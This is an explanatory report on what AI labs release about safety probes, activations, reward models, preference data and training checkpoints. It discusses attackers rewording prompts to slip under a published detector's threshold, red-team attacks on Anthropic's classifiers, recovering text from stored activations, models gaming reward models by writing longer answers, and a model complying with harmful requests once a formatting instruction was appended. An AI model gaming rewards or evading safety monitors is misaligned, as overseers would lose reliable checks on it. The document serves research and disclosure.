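
In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a linear probe could detect requests about biological weapons as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, and at lower cost. They gave only illustrative costs because the true figures depended on model details that they withheld "for commercial reasons". A probe's relative cost could therefore be sensitive even when the method is public.

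Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a later system that checks Claude's answers as it writes them. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in the training loss:

weight at t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

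Here z_t is the averaged score. If a conversation has two positions with scores of −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. Training therefore concentrates on the position that looks harmful and hardly penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless.

The probe sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 of the conversations the probe passed on. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight test questions.

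Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first classifiers. Anthropic also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with an earlier figure of 0.38%. But the paper's table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, so the improvement may be much smaller than that comparison suggests.

Both companies explained their methods in detail but kept the probes themselves.

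| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Formulas and pseudocode | Formulas |
| Error rates | For each type of prompt | Refusal rates and results of attacks |
| Cost | Relative to Gemini classifiers | Relative to earlier classifiers |
| Training data | Types and number of examples (3,175) | How the company generated it |
| Threshold | The rule, but not the value | Not given |
| Probe weights | Not published | Not published |

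### Should a company publish a working detector?

If attackers could run a detector privately, they could reword a request until its score fell below the threshold, without the company noticing or blocking their accounts. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which attackers bypassed most of the defences tested when they knew about them. They add that their own methods don't greatly reduce the success of attacks tailored to the defence. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 study that its evidence is limited because the attackers in its test data didn't know about the probes.

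The weights of a Gemini probe are probably less useful to attackers than its training data and threshold. Nobody outside Google has Gemini's activations, so outsiders couldn't run a published probe. But the training examples could show which kinds of attack Google had overlooked, and anyone with an ordinary account could try those. Secrecy achieves little for an open model, because people who run the model on their own computers can leave the probe out.

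One argument for release is that outside testing finds mistakes that developers miss. Other researchers found the threshold error in the Apollo probe and the confusion between obedience and truth because they could rebuild the probes. Nobody outside Google can run a similar check on the probe that protects Gemini.

Anthropic let outsiders, including FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States, attack versions of its system. These tests can find attacks that get through, but they aren't designed to show what a probe has learned or which harmless users it tends to block.

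DeepMind also tested its probe designs on Gemma 2 9B with public data, so outsiders can check those results and use the designs without learning about particular weaknesses in Gemini's defences. They still have to trust the error rates Google reports for the deployed probe.

### How much space activations take up

In Gemma 3 1B, the activation for one token at one layer has 1,152 numbers. In the common 16-bit format, each number takes two bytes:

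1,152 × 2 = 2,304 bytes per token

A token of English is about four characters long, so the activations at a single layer take up nearly 600 times as much space as the text. Storing that layer's activations for a billion tokens would take 2.3 terabytes, which helps explain why Gemma Scope 2 involved 110 petabytes of data.

Simple probes need much less storage. If researchers average the activations over each text, they store only one list of numbers per text. For 3,175 texts, that comes to about 7 megabytes with Gemma 3 1B.

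Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations when a probe uses only one layer, because researchers can then try many designs without running the main model again. They note that Anthropic instead generates activations during training, since its probes use many layers and the files would be larger in proportion. Long prompts require a lot of resources with either method. DeepMind's long prompts had up to about a million tokens, and including them in training increased resource use 22-fold.

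Researchers who work on open models usually publish text and code instead of activations. Anyone can download the model and regenerate the activations for any layer, with at most small rounding differences. Labelled text also remains useful when new models come out. In FIBS, whether a statement counts as false depends only on the transcript, so researchers can reuse the labels with other models.

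Outside researchers could train and test their own probes for a closed model only if the lab released stored activations. DeepMind's researchers use stored activations to train and test probes without reloading Gemini. But releasing the activations could help rivals and expose private text.

### Recovering text from activations

Deleting the original text from an activation dataset doesn't make the dataset anonymous. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Someone with the weights can try every possible first token, keep the one that produces the matching activation, and then do the same for each later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token message this way takes at most 5 million attempts.

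A lab can make it harder to recover the original text from stored activations by rounding the numbers, adding noise or averaging over tokens, but these changes also make the data less useful for some research. Some recovery methods require the model's weights. People without the weights might still train a decoder if they had enough examples of text paired with the model's activations, which a published dataset could supply.

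Activations can also reveal things that a writer never stated, such as the native language that NLAs helped to identify on Qwen3-8B.

The privacy risk is greatest when the text comes from users. DeepMind's harmless examples included real chat and coding requests, with personal information removed. Publishing activations for every token of those requests could reveal as much as publishing the requests, so a lab would need to check the activations as carefully as the text.

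### OpenAI's neuron explanations

Labs can also publish a summary of what activates each part of a model, which takes up far less space than stored activations. In May 2023, OpenAI released short explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, along with code and a viewer. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) describes the method. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron based on passages that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

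OpenAI chose an old open model for the public data and kept GPT-4's own neurons private, as it did again in its later work on SAEs. It acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, but hoped that other researchers would improve the method.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the explanations. It checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that fit its explanation and on no other text, and whether the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores from GPT-4 had problems. Researchers now label SAE features in much the same way, and Karne found that those labels can also mislead.

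## Reward models and human preference data

A reward model scores a whole answer, unlike a probe, which scores an activation. Developers use the reward model's scores to train other models, so it reflects much of what a lab wants its assistant to say. OpenAI published a reward model in 2020. NVIDIA, Ai2 and Skywork, a Chinese AI company, have published more since 2025, but the leading closed labs have not released the ones used to train their commercial models.

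### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used what is still the standard method. They showed paid labellers a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and asked which summary was better. Their reward model began as a copy of a language model that could already write summaries. They added a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If the labeller preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

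Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

As in a probe, σ turns a number into a probability, here the probability that a labeller would choose y_w.

Suppose the preferred summary scores 2 and the other scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, σ(−1.5) would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the scores in the right direction about 4.5 times as hard.

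The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2 and 0.5, so a single score can't be interpreted by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

The next step is to train the assistant with reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

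R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model does. If β is 0.05 and the assistant has become 100 times more likely to give an answer, the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23. The change still gives a net gain if the answer scores more than 0.23 above the alternatives.

### What outsiders can learn from a released reward model

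Anyone with a reward model can give it two answers that differ in one respect and see which scores higher. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with summaries that labellers had edited to improve. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model overvalued length, so a model trained against it could raise its score by writing more. OpenAI's summarizers did learn to write longer summaries, although people still preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

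Training too hard against a reward model makes such flaws worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers to optimize the reward model's score more and more strongly. People's ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Outsiders who have a copy of the reward model can look for these flaws, and researchers have deliberately trained models to exploit them.

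In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Scores differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer. The models also gave low scores to references to some groups, including Black people and Jews. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful answers, and warn that chatbots could inherit it.

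The developer's choices explain only part of how a reward model scores responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. Across ten models and 54 versions of the question, Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement.

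The team found the same difference in the Gemma and Llama models that the reward models were built on. When it trained its own reward models from both, using identical data and settings, the difference persisted. Someone who studies a lab's reward model could therefore mistake an unintended effect of pretraining for company policy.

Open weights can reveal some of the same information without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with the penalty above has a known ideal result, and rearranging its formula gives an implicit reward:

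r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Suppose a base model gives answer A with 1% probability and answer B with 2%, while the chat version gives A with 4% and B with 1%. A has become four times as likely and B half as likely, so A's implicit reward is higher by β log 8, or about 2.1β. A developer that publishes both versions of a model, as Google does with Gemma, has therefore already revealed part of its standards. This implicit reward is less precise than a reward model because it mixes the effects of every stage of post-training.

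### Releases from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source when summarizing, because labellers preferred summaries that did so. The company had asked the labellers only to check accuracy.

For the 2020 project, the researchers trained the labellers more carefully and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. OpenAI published 64,832 comparisons. Outsiders can also run the trained reward model and the summarizer using the code in OpenAI's repository, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. The published models had 1.3 billion parameters, while the largest summarizer OpenAI trained with human feedback had 6.7 billion.

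In 2022, Anthropic released human preference data for training a general assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful reply in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic published the helpfulness data first and the harmlessness data later. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in the data.

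Bai and colleagues argued that labs should routinely make such data public. They wrote that safety research needs many people who can test one another's claims, and that sharing data is the easiest way to allow this. They thought that language models could do harm but that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

A few paragraphs later, the same paper says that someone who can train a model to be harmless can also "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. OpenAI had already done this by accident, when a bug reversed the reward while it was training a GPT-2 model. The two passages are hard to reconcile. However, people who can run reinforcement learning on a language model could probably collect examples of harmful answers without Anthropic's help, so the release added little risk.

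In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as good, neutral or bad. In one example, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. It wrote that 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000, and gave that as the answer instead of 40,000. OpenAI's step-level reward model gave this solution a score of about 0.01. Labels for final answers can train a reward model to mark such a solution wrong, but step labels can also train it to locate the mistake.

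| Release | Human judgments | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Released at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | About 86,000 comparisons | Kept |
| OpenAI's PRM800K, 2023 | About 800,000 step labels | Kept, but OpenAI published its scores for many solutions |

Those scores cover up to 1,860 solutions for each test problem. Outsiders can use them to compare ways of choosing the best solution, but they can't score their own solutions.

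### Who publishes reward models now

NVIDIA has released reward models that it used to train its own main models. In December 2025, it published the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano under a licence that allows commercial use (NVIDIA, 2025). It released the one for Nemotron 3 Super, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603*, in March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), and a third, with 550 billion parameters, in June (NVIDIA, 2026).

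These are generative reward models, which write out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says that such models handle unfamiliar answers better than standard reward models do and are harder for the model in training to exploit. NVIDIA built the first two from an open Qwen3 model made by Alibaba. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when other companies train more models and has less to lose from openness than a company that sells access to a chatbot.

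Skywork's releases are much smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) presents eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, half built on Qwen3 and half on Llama. Ai2 released several reward models that it had trained while studying reward model evaluation.

No leading closed lab appears to have released a reward model that it used to train a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI did release a reward model in 2020, and NVIDIA published one in 2024. Christian and colleagues overlooked both when they wrote in their 2025 paper that no major lab had openly released a reward model. When researchers compare reward models, the only models they include from closed labs are general chatbots that they have asked to act as judges.

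### Why closed labs keep theirs

The reasons labs have stated mostly concern data. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promises to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which implies that NVIDIA lacks these rights for some of it. Bai and colleagues wrote that organizations may build preference data from users' conversations and then cite privacy as a reason not to share it. They called this an "ostensible" reason and suspected that commercial priorities also played a part. Their answer was to publish data collected for alignment and keep it separate from commercial data. Anthropic hasn't published the preference data behind its current Claude models.

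Labs probably have other reasons for withholding reward models and preference data, but these are inferences, since labs haven't given them for reward models specifically. Good labels are expensive, and OpenAI's 2020 data alone took thousands of hours of labelling. If DeepSeek did use Claude as a grader, rivals also seem to want a lab's judgments.

A reward model may also contain most of a lab's closed model. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model, and Ai2's experiments suggest that starting from a model closely related to the assistant works best. If Anthropic trained a reward model from a copy of Claude, releasing it would mean releasing slightly altered Claude weights. A lab could avoid this by training a reward model for release from someone else's open model, but that reward model would inherit different values.

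Labs might also fear that people would use a reward model to find answers that score well but are bad. This concern is weaker than it is for probes, because labs mostly use reward models to train a chatbot before releasing it. Secrecy matters more if the lab also uses the reward model to choose among the chatbot's possible answers to users.

### Testing reward models

Once reward models were public, researchers could compare them, and Ai2 introduced RewardBench for this purpose in 2024. The test has 2,985 prompts covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gets 50%.

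The best models soon scored above 90% on RewardBench, but these scores overstated their improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when developers used the models in training. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that moving from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench didn't reliably improve scores on other tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so developers had apparently been refining similar models to do well on RewardBench.

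*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. One section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring one right answer much higher than another.

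Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The highest score, 84.1%, belonged to one of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5% when used as judges. Nobody outside Google and Anthropic can test the reward models those companies use in training, so these scores don't show whether Skywork's reward models are better.

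Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predicted practical results. In one experiment, an open model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose the answer it rated highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, where 1 is perfect.

In the other experiment, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open Ai2 model, with reinforcement learning. The benchmark was much less informative here. It identified poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good assistants. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse assistants because they were built from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 instead of Tulu. The two models share a base, so even a modest difference in later training made the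 results worse.

The team concluded that developers should copy the recipe for a good reward model instead of using the released model. If this holds more widely, a closed lab's reward model would help a rival's training less than it seems, while its preference data and training code would help more. Researchers studying a lab's standards would still want the reward model itself.

### How researchers used the released data

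The early datasets have stayed in use longer than the models they came from, partly because they also work with methods that don't need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces r in the loss with the implicit reward and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. The unknown term c(x) cancels out because the loss depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

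*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparisons to test whether feedback from a language model could replace human feedback. The researchers also trained on a public dataset based on Reddit votes, but found no meaningful improvement after correcting for answer length. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons to study training that needs fewer computing resources because it updates only a small part of the model.

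Researchers are still using Anthropic's data in 2026. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divided 600 comparisons from the data among five simulated participants to study training across separate groups. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used the data to study biases in reward models. Both papers use it as a convenient shared test rather than to build the best possible assistant.

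### Weaknesses of the data and what replaced it

Bai and colleagues described some of the weaknesses themselves. Because crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply, the harmlessness data contains many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a dangerous request well, a skill the researchers compared to a hostage negotiator's. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. The team also let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and said that researchers alone shouldn't settle that question for models in public use.

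Companies with enough money soon collected their own data. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that its comparisons were longer on average and covered conversations with more turns than those in public datasets, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In 2025, Liu and colleagues complained more broadly that public preference data was often too narrow, labeled by language models, or collected without proper quality control.

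To fix this, they combined human and automatic labelling. People checked a small set of comparisons using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, using the human decisions as examples, and the process concentrated on cases that the current reward model got wrong. The researchers started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources, and trained their models on 26 million. One of the resulting models came first on RewardBench 2, which is some independent support for the approach.

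Smaller projects now tend to start from newer public datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, took most of its 130,000 training examples from an earlier Skywork collection and from UltraFeedback, which has automatic labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several datasets from 2025 that still rely on people's votes, including HelpSteer3, which covers general chat, science, code and several languages.

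PRM800K had a different problem, which was cost. Expert labels for every step are slow and expensive to collect, as *MM-PRM* (2025) explains. *OpenR* (2024) trained an open step-level reward model on a combination of PRM800K and automatically labelled data. A common substitute for expert labels is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead derives its labels from a mixture-of-experts model's confidence in choosing which of its parts should process each step.

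Step-level reward models still have weaknesses that cheaper labels haven't fixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing reward models of this kind usually fail on problems harder than the standard school and competition sets. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes without reasoning any better.

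For many tasks, developers now use rewards that don't depend on predicting a person's preference. A program can check a mathematical answer or test code, and a grader can apply written criteria to other work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes this as a standard stage of post-training. It reports that training NVIDIA's open model on software tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. For this kind of training, outside researchers would need the tasks and the grading rules.

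## Training checkpoints and training records

Researchers can learn little from a finished model about how training produced it. To study that process, they need checkpoints, which the research groups EleutherAI and Ai2 publish. The leading closed labs keep theirs private, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a record of how well their successive base models predict text.

### What a series of checkpoints makes possible

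Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test and see when the score rises. If they also know the order of the training data, they can look up what the model processed just before that point. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with different data or settings, which costs much less than training a model from the beginning.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research relies too heavily on finished models. One of their examples is neurons that respond to only one class of object. Researchers once hoped to use them to understand how a network works, but later studies found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. Someone with only the final weights could easily have mistaken them for an important part of the model.

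The main success of studying training checkpoints involves the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen in a text. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, at about the same time as models get better at learning from examples in a prompt. Researchers noticed the connection because they could compare the two changes over time.

### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the best-known set of checkpoints in 2023. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained base models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each of the 16 models processed about 300 billion tokens, and models trained on the same dataset received the text in the same order.

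EleutherAI saved each model before training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. This gave 154 checkpoints per model, compared with 30 for the GPT-Neo models, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so most neighboring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. At two bytes per parameter, the full series for one 12B model takes about 3.7 terabytes. EleutherAI also published a tool that recreates the exact text used at each step.

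The team used the checkpoints to find out when word frequency in the training data starts to affect a model's answers. After 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms appeared more often in the data. Smaller models showed little of this effect.

In another experiment, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that changing the pronouns caused the reduction.

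A third finding, that a text's position in training made no difference to how often models memorized it, was wrong. The team had expected models to memorize text from late in training more often, and later studies with better methods supported that expectation, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledged in 2026. EleutherAI's release gave other researchers the models, the data and its order, which they would need to check such a claim.

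### Forecasting memorization

Memorization matters to developers because a model that repeats its training text can expose personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which sequences Pythia 12B would memorize. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

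They tested two low-compute predictors, a smaller Pythia model and an early checkpoint of the 12B model. In each case, they assumed that the final 12B model would memorize the same sequences as the predictor.

Precision is the share of the predicted sequences that the final model did memorize. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized sequences that the predictor identified. Recall matters more here because a sequence that the predictor misses could leak after the developer has paid for the full training run. The compute shares below are estimated from model size and the amount of training text.

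| Predictor | Share of full training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8B model | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B model, middle checkpoint | 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A developer who checked the 12B model after 16% of training would have missed half the sequences it eventually memorized. At the late checkpoint, the developer would have found most of them, but would already have spent most of the budget. The team concluded that neither method was reliable enough unless a developer used a large share of the final model's compute.

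An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The team corrected the figures and changed its conclusions. It had shared drafts publicly, and it thanked several readers for finding errors in the results.

In their 2026 paper, Biderman and colleagues say this work showed that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller models do. The corrected figures don't support this after accounting for compute. For example, the 2.8B model had slightly higher recall than the middle checkpoint of the 12B model with about half the compute.

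Researchers have since had more success predicting memorization in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, then used it to predict what other models would memorize from new data. The classifier worked across subjects, model families and model sizes. Removing the sequences most at risk greatly reduced memorization and barely affected the models' usefulness. Forecasting memorization in pretraining is still an open problem, according to the 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues.

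### Ai2's Olmo models

The Pythia models are base models, so they can't show what happens when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, covers both stages. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announces models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data, code, checkpoints and logs.

The checkpoints cover general pretraining, a middle stage focused on mathematics and programming, and training on long texts. A table in *OLMo Hybrid 7B* shows that Ai2 also published models from successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers; DPO, which trains directly on preference data; and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Researchers can therefore test whether a behavior appeared before or after the model learned from preferences.

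On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models. Ai2 presents it as an updated counterpart to Pythia, since language models have changed substantially since 2023. All five share an architecture and a training recipe, which makes differences between sizes easier to interpret. Besides Ai2's usual checkpoints, code and logs, the release includes test results and some shorter experiments with other architectures.

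The Olmicro models are hybrids. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that such models combine attention, which can retrieve precise details from earlier in a text, with recurrent layers, which update a running summary at each token. This reduces the compute needed to process long texts. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says that some recent Qwen and Kimi models use the same kind of recurrent layer as Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that Ai2 released in March 2026. Findings about hybrid models may therefore be more relevant to current systems than findings from Pythia, which has no recurrent layers.

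### Tracing a fault to the data

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's releases to investigate a safety problem. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The model complied when a harmless formatting instruction was added to the end of the request.

To find which preference data caused the change in behavior, the researchers represented the change as a direction in the model's activations. They represented each pair of answers in the same way and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to that direction. For example, if the direction for the harmful behavior is (3, 1), a pair with the direction (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 and is much more likely to be a cause than a pair with the direction (−1, 2), which has a similarity of −0.14.

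The team then removed the highest-ranked pairs and trained the model again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that this reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Retraining makes the evidence much stronger because a pair can resemble a behavior without causing it. The team could run this test because they had the model from before DPO, the preference data and the training code. If Ai2 had released only the final weights, the researchers might still have noticed the behavior but could not have traced it to particular examples.

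A later project had much less success with a similar approach. It fine-tuned a 7B checkpoint of Olmo 3 using a version of Ai2's method that takes less compute, then tried to remove the examples responsible for several broad behaviors. To find those examples, it compared probes, a language model judge and a method based on Goodfire's. Except for refusals, filtering often worked no better than removing random examples. Broad behaviors may be harder to remove because they depend on examples throughout the dataset, rather than on the few identifiable examples that may cause a narrow fault like the one Goodfire studied.

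### Tracing abilities to their sources

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech asked a similar question about social reasoning, a useful ability that includes interpreting people's beliefs, emotions and intentions and making everyday moral choices. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's answer to a test question. Adding up the estimates shows which kinds of document contributed most.

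A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let g_train and g_test be lists showing how the loss on a training document and on a test question changes when each parameter rises slightly. One training step of size η on the document changes the loss on the question by about:

Change in test loss = −η (g_train · g_test)

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_train = (2, −1), g_test = (1, −1) and η = 0.01. The dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so the test loss falls by about 0.03, which means the document helped. A real model has billions of parameters and is trained on many documents, so researchers must approximate this calculation. They can repeat it at several checkpoints, since a document may help early in training and make little difference later.

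Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse two questions about a document's influence. One is how much the document affected a particular training run, which depends on the order of the data because later data tends to have more influence. The other is how much the document would matter on average across training runs with shuffled data.

Ai2 also offers a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's output. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, it can help users tell whether an answer comes from memory. But a matching passage doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from it, and the tool can't find a source that expresses the same idea in different words.

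Some studies need the training data more than the checkpoints. Researchers at Saarland University and the Montreal institute Mila used Olmo 7B and its pretraining data to study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. They showed that how often a fact appeared in the data strongly affects how hard it is to remove. One of them, Aravind Krishnan, told Ai2 that such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. If a model's training data were private, researchers would have to guess how often each fact appeared in it.

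### Open weights without a training history

Companies that publish open weights usually share much less about training. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published the finished reasoning models without their base models or any intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's documentation describes the pretraining data in general terms, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. Outsiders can examine how gpt-oss behaves but can't compare it with the model before post-training.

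Google published base and chat versions of Gemma 3. Alibaba has done the same for many Qwen models, and Moonshot did so for Kimi K2 in 2025. Comparing the two versions of a model shows the combined effect of post-training, but not which stage caused a change or when abilities appeared during pretraining.

Even so, a base model is useful to other developers. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's base models with public ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Magic says it matched that model's ability to predict text with about 50 times less computation. If DeepSeek had released only a chat version, the comparison would have been much less meaningful, because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text.

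Companies may withhold intermediate checkpoints for several reasons. Competitors can use a series of checkpoints to see how quickly a model improved and when its developer changed the training data. Early checkpoints also lack the safety training that comes later, although a published base model lacks it too. Cost is a less convincing reason, since storing the files is cheap compared with training a large model.

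### Retired closed models

Outside researchers can lose access to a closed model when its developer retires it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model that many research papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. By contrast, anyone with a copy of Pythia can repeat an experiment run on it in 2023 without asking EleutherAI.

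In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps future research possible, but outsiders still need Anthropic's permission to use a model it has retired.

OpenAI also appears to have kept old weights. In November 2026, it published a score for GPT-3.5 on its current test data, which would have been very hard to produce without a copy of the model. GPT-3.5's weights may contain memorized personal information, and releasing them could reveal design choices that OpenAI still uses, even though the model might seem safer to release now that public models have overtaken it.

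### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

That score was part of the record that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, also called log-perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it:

Loss = average of −ln p(correct next token)

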